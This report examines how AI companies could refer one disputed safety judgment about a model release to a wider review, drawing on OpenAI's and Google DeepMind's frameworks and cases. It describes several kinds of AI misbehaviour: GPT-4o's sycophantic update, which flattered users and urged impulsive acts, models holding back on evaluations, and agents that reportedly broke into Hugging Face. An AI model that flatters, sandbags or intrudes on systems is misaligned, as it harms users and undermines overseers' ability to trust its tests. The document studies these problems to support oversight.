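# Referring one disputed safety question about an AI model release to a wider review

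## How a model release is decided, and what it means to refer one question

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before they release a new model, they have to settle several separate safety questions, such as whether the model could help someone build a weapon, or whether its safeguards hold against people who try to get around them. Each answer is a safety judgment. Together, the judgments support one release decision, which makes the model available, with stated safeguards, to staff, selected customers or the public.

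People inside a company can agree on most of these judgments and still disagree about one. The company could refer the disputed judgment to a larger, more senior or more independent group and leave the rest of the release decision unchanged. No AI company appears to have published a procedure solely for this, although some have similar arrangements.

### From tests to a decision

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies cover safeguards for deployment and express at least an intention to have some form of oversight. Nine include conditions for halting a planned deployment. Nine set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards.

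These companies follow roughly the same steps from a trained model to a release. They begin with evaluations, in which testers give the model tasks related to a particular danger, such as guiding a person with little training through laboratory work. Good testers also give the model tools and extra computing time, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The company then compares the results with its thresholds. If the model has reached or come near a threshold, staff assess the safeguards, which include training the model to refuse certain requests, filters, checks on who is using it, and protection of its files against theft. Some companies also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

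An internal safety group, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, usually reads this material and advises the leadership. An executive or a committee of executives then decides. A board may oversee the decision, and OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a release. Outsiders mostly advise. In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the developer adds safety margins according to how uncertain the results are, and independent assessment "may inform" the outcome.

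A company can release a model in stages. When Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, it gave access first to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders, with paying customers next and a wider rollout after that, as The Indian Express reported in *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model to hunt security bugs?* (2026).

### Google DeepMind's framework and councils

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, works under the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* that version 3.1, from April 2026, was still the newest edition in late September. Under the framework, Google first identifies risks, then assesses the risk a model would pose without safeguards, applies mitigations, assesses the risk that remains (the "residual risk"), and decides whether to accept it.

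The thresholds come in two grades. A model that reaches a Critical Capability Level may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if it has no mitigations. A Tracked Capability Level, new in version 3.1, is lower and covers harm that is significant but not severe. In the domain of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), a model reaches the critical level if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level to warn that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment.

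If the assessment shows that a model has reached none of the levels, Google considers its risk acceptable for further development and deployment. If the model has reached a level for misuse, an external release can go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the residual risk acceptable, and at a critical level the evidence must include a safety case. The considerations include how well the safeguards work, how wide the release is, and whether other public models already offer the same capability with weaker protection. For low-risk external releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, the governance function can accept the risk without a full capability assessment. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in AI research.

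Which body is the "appropriate governance function"? Version 3.1 contains no name. Version 2.0, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), was more specific about a neighbouring step. Once a model reached an alert threshold, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council or the Trust & Compliance Council would review and approve the response plan. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.)

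Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page lists the leaders of two of these councils. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility, chair the Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates projects against Google's AI principles and advises the teams that run them. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads the AGI Safety Council, which advises on safety measures (Google DeepMind, 2025). The laboratory's separate Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). An AGI Futures Council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, advises the board and management on long-term opportunities and risks.

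There are at least four councils and a forum, and the public has no description of how a disagreement would move between them. The governance section of version 3.1 is a single paragraph that mentions "escalation procedures". In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, objected that the section leaves out who is responsible for which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment, and what happens when internal teams disagree.

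### One release, four judgments

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to offer a new model to the public, with filters against dangerous requests and monitoring of how people use it. The release decision depends on four safety judgments.

| Safety judgment | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Biological capability is below the threshold | Trials of how much the model helps people with little training | **Disputed** |
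| Safeguards resist misuse | Attempts by testers to trick the model into giving dangerous help | Agreed |
| Risk from misaligned behaviour is low | Tests for deception, overreach and evasion of human oversight | Agreed |
| Monitoring is adequate | Trials of how often monitors catch misuse and misbehaviour | Agreed |

Misaligned behaviour here means that the model pursues something its developers did not intend. The division is simplified but realistic. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on CBRN, safeguards against misuse, loss of control (which includes an assessment of the model's alignment) and monitoring. It also has sections on cyberattacks and manipulation.

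In the invented company, the head of the biology team made the first judgment, concluding that the model was below the threshold because novices who used it planned laboratory work only slightly better than novices with a search engine. A biosecurity specialist on the staff thinks this conclusion is wrong. Nobody objects to the other three judgments, but they depend partly on the first, because safeguards that suffice for a model below the threshold may be too weak for one above it.

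### What counts as a referral

A referral sends one disputed safety judgment from whoever first made it to a wider body. In this case, the head of the biology team makes the first judgment, and the wider body might be five outside biosecurity experts or a committee of the company's board.

The wider body needs terms of reference, a written statement of what it must answer and what it may not decide. Here it would have to answer whether the model's biological capability is below the threshold, and it could not decide the other three judgments or the launch itself. It also needs a standard of review, which sets how far it should defer to the first answer. The standard can range from checking only that the biology team followed its own procedure to deciding the question afresh. During the review, the company may impose a hold, a suspension of all or part of the release.

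Referral resembles several more familiar procedures but differs from each. In an appeal against the whole release, somebody asks a higher authority to decide whether the model should go out at all, which reopens the three agreed judgments. A report of rule-breaking is an accusation, for instance that the biology team skipped a test that company policy required. The specialist in the example makes no accusation, because the team did the work and the specialist only thinks it drew the wrong conclusion. A whistleblower discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger, often to a regulator or the press and often because the ordinary channels have failed, and much of the law on whistleblowing concerns protection from retaliation. Referral is an ordinary channel for getting a question answered.

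A routine second opinion is the easiest to confuse with a referral, because both concern a single question. But a company can seek a second opinion when nobody disagrees, and the first decision-maker can ignore it. Much of the outside testing that AI companies commission before a launch is a second opinion of this kind. It can reveal a dispute, but it doesn't settle who will resolve it.

### What the disagreement is about

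When the biologist and the specialist disagree about whether the model is below the threshold, they could be arguing about any of four things, and the right wider body to consult depends on which one it is.

They may disagree about a fact. Perhaps the model gave a correct answer at a step where novices usually fail, and the graders marked the answer as useless. More expert graders could probably settle that.

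They may accept the results and disagree about the method. The testers may have given the model too few attempts or no tools, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. The CBRN part of the Argon report covers that last possibility in a subsection on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared cover the problem of drawing out a model's full capability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of problem: those where science has reached no consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on the right practice but carry it out badly. This distinction is useful in a dispute about method. A reviewer can tell the biology team if it ignored an accepted practice, but if no accepted practice exists,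 a bigger panel may be divided in the same way.

No further experiment will settle a dispute about acceptable risk. Both sides might agree that the model raises a novice's chance of success from 1 to 2 in 10,000 but disagree about whether a company may impose that increase on the public. Google concedes that its risk assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It also lets its reviewers treat a competitor's equally capable but less protected model as a reason why its own release adds little risk. Someone could accept every measurement in such an assessment and still reject that reason. Expertise in biology helps little with these disputes, and arguably a board or a public authority should decide them.

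Finally, the dispute may be about what the policy requires. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Google as writing that it "cannot rule out" that Argon, without mitigations, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information, as well as the tracked level for stealth. Google's rules for accepting risk depend on whether a model has *reached* a level, so someone has to interpret whether being unable to rule out that a model is approaching a level should count as reaching it. People who know the policy and its purpose are better placed to do this than virologists. Google had put mitigations in place for Argon anyway, but at a company that had not, the release might depend on this interpretation.

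These categories overlap in practice, and a current trend makes them harder to separate. Mowshowitz observes that AI companies increasingly make holistic assessments, in which they run many tests and then judge the results as a whole. Mowshowitz thinks this works only where the safety culture is strong. It also makes it harder to isolate one question for referral. If the head of the biology team reached a conclusion from a general impression of forty tests, someone must work out which part of that impression the specialist disputes before the question can be referred.

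### Five questions for any arrangement

Organisations differ a good deal in how they handle a disputed judgment, and the differences that matter come out under five questions.

1. **Who may ask for a referral?** It could be any employee, only the people who worked on the judgment, or only senior managers.
2. **Who selects the questions that go forward?** If the first decision-maker selects, that person can bury the dispute. If every request goes forward, the wider body may drown in them.
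3. **What exactly must the wider body answer?** "Is the model below the biological threshold?" and "was the team's conclusion reasonable?" can have different answers on the same evidence.
4. **What happens to the release in the meantime?** The company can wait, release to a limited group, or carry on.
5. **What force does the answer have?** It may bind the company, or it may be advice that an executive can overrule, with or without published reasons.

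Google's published framework settles little of this. It withholds a model that has reached a misuse level from external users until the governance function accepts the risk. But in the invented case, once the biology team has placed the model below every threshold, its risk counts as acceptable, and the framework provides no hold if a colleague thinks the team misplaced it. The phrase about escalation is the framework's only guidance on who may ask for a review, who selects the reviewers and what question they would answer.

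Other AI companies have published more about their review bodies, but little about how those bodies handled any particular disagreement. Even the 217-page Argon report mainly describes tests and conclusions. Anthropic's Risk Reports, one section of which was reviewed by an outside party in a published review, come closer to showing how a disputed judgment is examined.

Older institutions have left a fuller record. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a written procedure for staff who dissent from a safety decision, the US Food and Drug Administration has published the internal arguments over a contested drug, and appeals courts can rehear one issue out of a larger case. Ziosi and colleagues cite work that adapts risk management from nuclear power and aviation to frontier AI, so there is some precedent for borrowing from other fields. The fit is imperfect because an AI company judges its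 own model while its competitors are releasing theirs, whereas a regulator rules on somebody else's product and a court has no launch date.

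## GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o: doubts that did not reach a wider body

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has at least twice faced one unresolved question about a release and proceeded without an independent ruling on it. In 2023 the question was whether the model GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review, and in 2025 it was whether an update to another model, GPT-4o, behaved well enough for public release. Accounts of the two cases come from sworn testimony and OpenAI's own post-mortem.

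### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a review?

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, on November 6, 2023. At the time, OpenAI and Microsoft, a major investor, shared a Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. The DSB reviewed new models, and some additions to existing ones, before their public release. The dispute was about whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go through this wider review.

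The main account comes from Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. She gave it in a deposition for *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who owns a competing AI company, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the company's conversion to a for-profit business. The court watched a recording of the deposition in May 2026. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her the legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021, and found that his version and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

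According to Murati, the model did get its review, but nobody independent decided whether the review was required.

Most of the evidence comes from Murati. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, included the episode in a 52-page memo about Altman, in a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, he confirmed that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, and he conceded that he had only thought he knew whether Altman opposed it. Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, also testified that Altman had misreported the lawyers' view, but she had received Sutskever's memo, so her account may not be independent. The closest thing to outside confirmation is Kwon's own denial. According to Mowshowitz's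 summary in *OpenAI #12*, the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey wrote in 2025 that OpenAI's top lawyer denied having given the opinion, but even that denial may have reached Hagey through Murati's screenshots.

Altman does not appear to have answered this particular charge in public. Under cross-examination he said he did not think he had misled people in business, the German broadcaster DW reported. Still, some points count in his favor. Murati called her criticism of him "completely management related", and she supported his return after the directors dismissed him. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, thought the trial documents mostly confused Murati's own story. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports OpenAI's argument that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor.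 OpenAI won the case, according to AInauten's *Meet the lawyer who beat Elon Musk* (2026), but the case was about its turn away from its non-profit origins, so the outcome doesn't establish who was right about the DSB.

It is also possible that Altman misunderstood Kwon. Kwon, a lawyer, might have called the point arguable, and Altman might have heard that no review was necessary. This is speculation, but it would fit both Kwon's denial and Murati's testimony that the statement was untrue.

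Both sides of the question were reasonable. One could regard a faster, cheaper GPT-4 as the same model that OpenAI had already released, or object that changes made for speed can alter a model's behaviour and that a lower price brings in new users with new purposes. Mowshowitz, who thinks Altman's conduct justified dismissal, called the decision to bypass the DSB "not crazy", though he was writing a year before the court saw Murati's testimony that the model did go through the DSB. The dispute was about what a policy required, so someone with authority over the DSB's rules could probably have settled it in an afternoon by reading them and writing down an answer.

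The dispute instead became part of a larger one over whether to dismiss Altman. Sutskever prepared the memo at the request of the independent directors, and he believed they should dismiss him. In November 2023 they did so, together with Sutskever, who was also a director. More than 750 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A written ruling on GPT-4 Turbo would probably not have prevented this, because the directors had many other complaints. But it would have given them a document about the DSB, rather than one executive's report of what another had said about a third.

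### Earlier trouble with the same board

According to several accounts, the DSB had already been bypassed once by then, when Microsoft ran GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, before the DSB had reviewed the model. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the episode at the trial, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She thought the risk from that model was low but worried about the precedent. In Hagey's account, as Mowshowitz summarises it, Altman allowed the test to go ahead without the DSB's approval and did not tell the directors about the breach. TechCrunch counts the test among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss him.

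Hagey also reported that in the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors the joint body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting.

A referral procedure would have done little about either the Indian test or the three enhancements. Nobody is reported to have argued beforehand that the Indian test was exempt from review. The test went ahead, and the directors found out later. Referral depends on somebody raising the question in time. A company that wants to prevent such a launch needs a simpler control, such as a rule that engineers cannot release a model to the public until they have the reviewers' written approval. The directors could have avoided the confusion over the three enhancements by receiving the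 DSB's decisions directly.

OpenAI soon adopted something close to that last idea. In December 2023, ETV Bharat reported, it announced its Safety Advisory Group, which would send all safety reports to the leadership and the directors at the same time. The directors could reverse the leadership's decisions. The board's Safety and Security Committee followed in May 2024, according to an update on OpenAI's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). The timing does not prove that the trouble over the DSB prompted these changes, but under the new arrangement the directors no longer had to rely on the chief executive's account of what the reviewers had found.

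The GPT-4 Turbo question is harder to cover this way, because if a manager decides that a release needs no review, staff may never write the report that the advisory group and the directors are supposed to read.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The second dispute was about how GPT-4o behaved towards users. The model had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had since released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post-mortem from May 2, describes how an update released on April 24 and 25 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour raises safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT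 each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to cause the sycophancy. Late in a model's training, developers have it write responses, score them with several "reward signals", and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

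Before the launch, the update went through four kinds of check:

- **Offline evaluations** are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good.
- **Safety evaluations** could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, along with the model's answers in high-stakes situations such as conversations about suicide.
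- **A/B tests** gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those for the old one. The users seemed to like the new version.
- **Spot checks**, which staff called "vibe checks", had experienced model designers talk with the model at length and judge whether it behaved as it should.

Only the spot checks produced a warning, and it was vague. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about a change in its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers there were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of the company's deployment checks tested for sycophancy.

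OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable figures and the testers' unease, and it launched because users had responded well. It later said this was "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday they began rolling back fully to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

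The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That seems right, with some allowance for hindsight. OpenAI wrote its account after a public embarrassment, when the testers' remarks looked more significant than they had a week before. It did not disclose how many testers had doubts, how strongly they expressed them, or how often they had felt the same about earlier updates that turned out fine. If expert testers find something slightly off in most new versions, a manager's decision to discount that feeling is defensible.

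OpenAI then promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking one. It also said it would block a launch on qualitative signals alone, even when the A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers could try some models early, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

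### Would a referral have helped?

With GPT-4 Turbo, a referral would have taken little work. The wider body would have needed the DSB's rules, a description of how the new model differed from GPT-4, and a signed opinion from Kwon. Choosing that body would have been harder. Altman had an interest in a quick launch. The DSB could have ruled on its own remit, as courts often do, but Microsoft, which shared the board with OpenAI, had just as much reason to want the product and had already run the Indian test without approval. OpenAI's independent directors were probably the best choice, since they could have answered a question about rules without much technical knowledge.

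Murati's solution, sending the model to the DSB anyway, took even less effort. When people disagree about whether a model needs a review, and the review is easy to do, they can just do it. A referral would also have settled the question for the next model. Without one, OpenAI depended on a senior executive who doubted what she had heard, knew whom to ask, and had the authority to act on her doubt. A junior engineer who received the same message from the chief executive would probably have taken it as final.

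A better way of referring the model to the DSB would not have guaranteed a better examination. Toner testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, and she compared making AI models to alchemy. There is also no report that GPT-4 Turbo did harm that a stricter review would have caught, so the case for a referral here is that it would have established a habit of referring disputed safety questions.

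The outcome of a wider review of GPT-4o would have depended heavily on how the question was worded. If OpenAI had asked five senior people whether the decision to launch was reasonable, they would very likely have said yes, because they would have seen good evaluations, satisfied users and a few colleagues who felt something was off. A vaguer question, such as whether the model was good enough, would have reopened the whole decision and given them no particular reason to focus on the model's tone.

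It would have been more useful to ask the narrower question of whether the favourable results bore on what the testers had noticed. Anyone with access to the plans for the update could have answered this before the launch, even without diagnosing the problem as sycophancy. The offline evaluations did not measure sycophancy. The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval, whether or not it has become worse to talk to, so the good A/B result was weak evidence against the testers' worry.

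That finding would have justified a further test, though it would not have proved that the model was unsafe. OpenAI already employed researchers on mirroring and emotional reliance who could have helped design the test. There was probably time to run it, since OpenAI has mentioned no deadline for the April update, which it had expected to be fairly subtle, and the older version was good enough to go back to. A hold of a week or two would have delayed improvements to the model's memory and the freshness of its information. A small panel might still have missed the problem, since the A/B testers had used the model without complaint. On balance, a referral would have improved the odds of catching the problem, provided that the panel could order new tests and did not simply defer to the people running the launch.

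OpenAI probably had no existing body that would have taken the question. Earlier that April, the company had revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy the Safety Advisory Group works under. CyberScoop reported that the framework concentrated on severe harms, applied to deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, and explicitly excluded abuses involving persuasion. A chatbot that had become too eager to please did not clearly fall within that scope. The testers could voice their unease to the people running the launch, but OpenAI did not describe anyone above those people whom the testers could go to.

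The new rules partly fix this, because a tester's doubt can now block a launch without a number to support it. But OpenAI did not say who would decide the next time testers' judgments conflict with measurements. If the managers responsible for the launch also weigh the doubts about it, they can fully comply with the new rules and still make the same decision they made in April 2025.

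## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its board committee

OpenAI already had a written procedure for dangers more serious than a flattering chatbot, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to speed up AI research.

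Each kind has two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented danger and needs safeguards even during development.

### Who decides

Appendix B of the framework sets out who does what. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews the evidence on each deployment the framework covers and recommends what to do. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or their designee, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk and whether to deploy. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review those decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different one.

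The leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership can renew, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. Appendix B has no voting rule, and it gives members who disagree with the chair no way to send their own opinion upwards. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, so its records might at least include the disagreement.

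The leadership can act without the SAG. According to Appendix B, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning that it cannot block a decision by prolonging the debate. The rule is sensible, because an advisory group that could delay a launch indefinitely would have a veto it was never given. But it also means that an open question before the SAG does not put a launch on hold. OpenAI has promised not to deploy a High model until its safeguards are adequate, but that promise is little help while people still disagree about whether the model is High.

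Appendix B provides a fast track for rare cases where a severe risk develops quickly, for instance because staff suddenly learn something new about a model. The SAG then handles the report urgently, and its chair works with the leadership on an immediate response. A specialist who believes a test result is wrong, but sees no emergency, would have trouble using this procedure.

The SAG's independence depends on whose judgment is in dispute. If a biologist and the head of a testing team disagree, the SAG provides a truly wider review, because its members are more senior and have a broader view. It is less independent if the chief executive made the disputed judgment, since the chief executive appoints its members and receives their advice, and only the board is above both.

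The framework specifies who should answer the question that Murati and Altman left unresolved in 2023. The SAG makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, but someone must first notice the uncertainty and tell the SAG.

### Separating out one question

Every covered model first goes through automated tests. OpenAI has set "indicative thresholds" for these tests, which are scores that suggest the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that should affect how the SAG interprets them. The SAG can then conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive".

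A deep dive is the closest thing in the framework to a referral. It can include laboratory studies, assessments by outside organisations, attempts by human experts to draw out the dangerous capability, and anything else the SAG requests. It can address a single capability. The SAG has similar options when it reviews safeguards. It can recommend deployment, request more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and suggest other conditions. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is close to the purpose of referring a single question.

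The SAG may also ask independent experts, who need not know much about AI, for an opinion on the evidence. For example, a virologist could comment on whether a model's laboratory advice would work, and the SAG would include that opinion in what it considers.

| Route | Who can start it | What it produces | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep dive | SAG | New evidence on a capability | SAG weighs it and advises the leadership |
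| Further test of safeguards | SAG | Evidence on whether they work | SAG weighs it and advises the leadership |
| Independent expert opinion | SAG | An outside reading of the evidence | SAG treats it as one input |
| Demand for information | SSC | Reports from the leadership | SSC can continue its review, and the board can reverse the decision |
| Formal concern | Any employee | An investigation, where appropriate | OpenAI corrects a substantiated breach |

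If the biosecurity specialist from the hypothetical case worked at OpenAI, they could ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, which OpenAI gives employees subject to limits on sensitive material. They could also raise a concern about how the company was implementing the framework. They could not require a deep dive or make the SAG answer a particular question.

That matters most when the automated tests stay below their indicative thresholds, because the SAG may then conclude that the model is below High and recommend nothing further. The specialist's complaint may be that the tests miss something. Under the framework, the SAG is supposed to weigh all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, so it can consider this complaint. But it first has to learn of the complaint, probably from a report that the testing team helped to write.

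### Whether Appendix B still applies

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the earlier Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The new document refers readers to Appendix B for details of deployment governance.

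The newer framework adds another board, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, who oversee the risks it covers for EU purposes. Material changes to the framework go to both these directors and the SSC. OpenAI has not explained what would happen if the Irish directors and the SSC disagreed about a model.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement since. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with two new models on November 17, still includes a Preparedness Assessment with the High and Critical levels. The April 2025 rules are therefore the best available guide to how OpenAI decides, though its practice may have changed.

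### The committee that can delay a release

The SSC took roughly its present form in September 2024. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reports that the new committee gained the power to delay releases and no longer included Altman, who had sat on an earlier version. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. The other members Engadget named were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the committee had by then reviewed the criteria for judging whether the o1 model was fit to launch and the results of the model's safety tests.

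The committee's position changed again in October 2025, when OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The SSC stayed with the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, has examined those conditions in detail. On safety and security, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The SSC can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release.

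This is stronger than Appendix B, which predates the restructuring and leaves reversals to the board, but it is hard to tell how much stronger. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract language or explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. The term obviously covers a cyberattack threshold but might not cover a chatbot's habit of flattering people.

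The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee "sort of formally requested a delay of models" on two occasions. On many other occasions, he said, it asked for information or more data before its final review, and waiting for the answers also delayed the model. Kolter also testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

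The requests for data are more interesting here than the formal delays. When a committee asks for better evidence on one point and waits for it before finishing its review, it has in effect separated out that question and imposed a hold. It can do this without accusing anyone of a mistake or rejecting the whole release. This may be the most common way a wider body at OpenAI affects a launch.

Little else about these episodes is public. Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed, for how long, what it wanted to know, or whether the answers changed any safeguard or conclusion. Nor did he say whether the committee found the problems itself or took up doubts that staff had raised. The lack of pushback might mean that executives respect the committee, or that its requests were small enough to grant easily.

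Not For Private Gain doubts that the SSC has the capacity for close oversight. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the Foundation had staff dedicated to helping them, although it had hired people for grant-making and general operations. Under the restructuring agreements, the corporation must give the Foundation the resources and personnel it reasonably needs. As of September 2026, the Foundation had no chief executive of its own, and every director except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI had a year from the restructuring to appoint a second director who served only the Foundation, and had not yet done so.

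OpenAI does not appear to have answered the criticism about staffing. The campaign bases that criticism on a lack of public evidence, so the committee may have help that OpenAI has never mentioned. Its four part-time directors can read a summary and ask good questions, but they don't have time to rerun dozens of evaluations themselves. If they rely on OpenAI's employees to analyse a disputed test, they may be asking the people who made the first judgment to check it.

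### Did Astra reach the Critical threshold?

The framework had its most public test in August 2026, over whether a model called Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if, with suitable tools and no human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from beginning to end.

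On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It based this on assessments by outside experts and several days of preliminary tests, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this was not yet a final classification. OpenAI continued testing and planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate the model's cyber capabilities before deployment.

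OpenAI had thus separated the question of whether Astra had reached the threshold, which would take weeks to answer, from whether the company could rule that out, which took days. The answer to the second question was enough to justify precautions. The *Frontier Governance Framework* had described this practice, stating that OpenAI had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. Google's published rules do not specify what such a finding requires. OpenAI's approach defaults to caution, so safeguards can begin before testers resolve a disagreement.

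The company paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, while other work on the model continued. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that by mid-August OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and many research jobs were waiting for more secure environments. The company had also extended monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools. The monitoring added an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed for the activity it covered.

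Only part of this resulted from the threshold judgment. OpenAI was also responding to the discovery that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and it would probably have tightened security without the finding about Astra. But the extension of monitoring to all of Astra's tool use followed directly from the August 7 determination. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28.

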